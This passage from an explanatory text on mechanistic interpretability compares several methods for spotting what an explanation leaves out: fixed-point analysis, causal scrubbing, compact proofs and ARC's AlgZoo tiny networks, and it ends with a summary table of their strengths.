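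David Sussillo and Omri Barak used this kind of analysis on trained networks in *Opening the Black Box* (2013). One of their networks had to remember the last pulse on each of three channels. They searched for states where the network's activity hardly changes, then studied how the activity moves near those states. They found eight stable points, one for each combination of the three memories, and unstable points between them that shape how the activity moves from one combination to another.

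This analysis uses the whole function f, so it doesn't overlook a constant. If the one-unit network also added a constant 0.3 at each step, the dividing point would move from 0 to about −0.31, and a negative pulse would have to be stronger to change the memory. The researcher would see this effect without having to find anything the constant represents. But the search can miss fixed points in a large network, and the results hold only for the inputs studied. A transformer also uses different weights in every layer, so the step from one layer to the next has no fixed points of this kind.

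### Relevance, role and organisation

Finding that a stage matters is only part of explaining it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates three claims that researchers often conflate. A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the operation it performs. A mechanism's organisation is the way these roles depend on one another.

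For example, removing or patching the name mover heads can establish that they are relevant. To test whether their role is copying, Wang and colleagues fed the state for a name directly through each head's output weights and found the same name among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time. To learn how the heads are organised, they changed only the signal passing from one group of heads to another.

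Hu and colleagues take an example of neural organisation from experiments on mice. While a mouse waits to make a movement, cells on both sides of its motor cortex show activity that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity was disturbed but soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the wait ended. The two sides therefore seem partly redundant, with each able to restore the other, which silencing only one side would not have revealed.

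Zero ablation can show that a constant, such as the toy's third number, matters, but not what it does. Causal scrubbing and the completeness tests on circuits mostly check which components matter and how they are organised. They run each component with its original weights, so an explanation can pass them without describing how any component works.

### Proofs and very small networks

Another approach is to use an explanation to prove a bound on a model's performance, so that anything the explanation leaves out can loosen the bound. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues used explanations of small transformers, trained to output the largest number in a short list, to prove that they reach at least a certain accuracy. For lists of four numbers from a vocabulary of 64, checking all 16.8 million lists would prove this without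 any understanding of the model. A researcher who knows how the model works can write a shorter proof. Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing proofs on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

This test can expose a missing stage because a proof that omits one fails. For example, a proof that the toy model classifies "very good" as favourable has to include the third number. If the proof establishes only that this number lies between 0 and 1, the neuron's value could be anywhere from 0 to 2 and the final pleasantness anywhere from 2 to −2, so the proof fails. It also fails if it omits an operation in the weights or some content that nobody has recognised. However, a proof can include a number without anyone understanding what the number is for, and this only makes the proof longer.

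The main obstacle is that a proof must allow for small errors with no pattern all adding up in the same direction. If an explanation leaves 100 errors of up to 0.01 each, the proof must allow for a total of 1, though errors with random signs would typically add up to about 0.1. This makes useful proofs much harder for larger models.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation, looks for explanations that give good estimates without proving them. ARC's standard is that a good explanation should let someone estimate a network's accuracy from its weights at least as well as they could by using the same amount of computation to run the network on random examples.

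In early 2026, ARC released AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each, as a challenge to other researchers. Some are recurrent networks that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest. With h hidden units and n input numbers, such a network has h + h² + hn parameters.

| Hidden units | Numbers in the list | Parameters | ARC's explanation in early 2026 |
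|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | full |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | full |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | partial |

For two numbers, it is possible to choose the ten parameters by hand. Let the first step compute

p = max(0, x₁) and q = max(0, −x₁),

and the second

s = max(0, x₂ − p + q) and t = max(0, −x₂ + p − q).

Since p − q is always x₁, s is positive only when x₂ > x₁, and t is positive only when x₁ > x₂. The network answers "first" if s is larger than t and "second" if t is larger than s. For the list (3, 5), p is 3, q is 0, s is 2 and t is 0, so it correctly answers "first". These few lines explain every parameter and prove that the network is right whenever the two numbers differ.

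Nothing comparable existed for the 432-parameter network. ARC's researchers could describe what some of its 16 units do, but these descriptions together did not explain how often the network is right, even though the researchers could see every weight and activation and the task can be stated in one sentence. The 67-million-parameter model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed is more than 150,000 times larger, so their decomposition should not be taken as an explanation that meets ARC's standard.

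### Matching the analyses to the omissions

No single analysis covers every omission in a large model. Interventions on activations work at scale and can find unread content, but they can find a constant only by substituting a value outside its normal range. Weight analyses and proofs can account for constants and operations, but so far they have been convincing mainly on small networks. Olah's comparison of Jacobians belongs with the weight analyses and proofs, because it checks how a layer responds to changes as well as what it outputs. None of these analyses can settle (d), which depends on the theory of content.

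| Analysis | (a) Constant state | (b) Operation in the weights | (c) Unread content | (d) Information without representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| removing subsets from circuit and model | missed with averages; found with zeros | not described | found if the search tries the right subset | not settled |
| spoiling and restoring components | missed if values come from other texts | shows how routes combine | finds backups | not settled |
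| causal scrubbing | missed | exposes false connections, not how a part works | found if it affects performance | not settled |
| parameter decomposition | included in the weights, but a label may omit it | described, apart from nonlinearities | may show which weights use it | not settled |
| fixed points and trajectories | its effect is included | described, in recurrent networks | found if it changes where the state settles | not settled |
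| compact proofs | omission weakens the proof | omission weakens the proof | omission weakens the proof | not settled |
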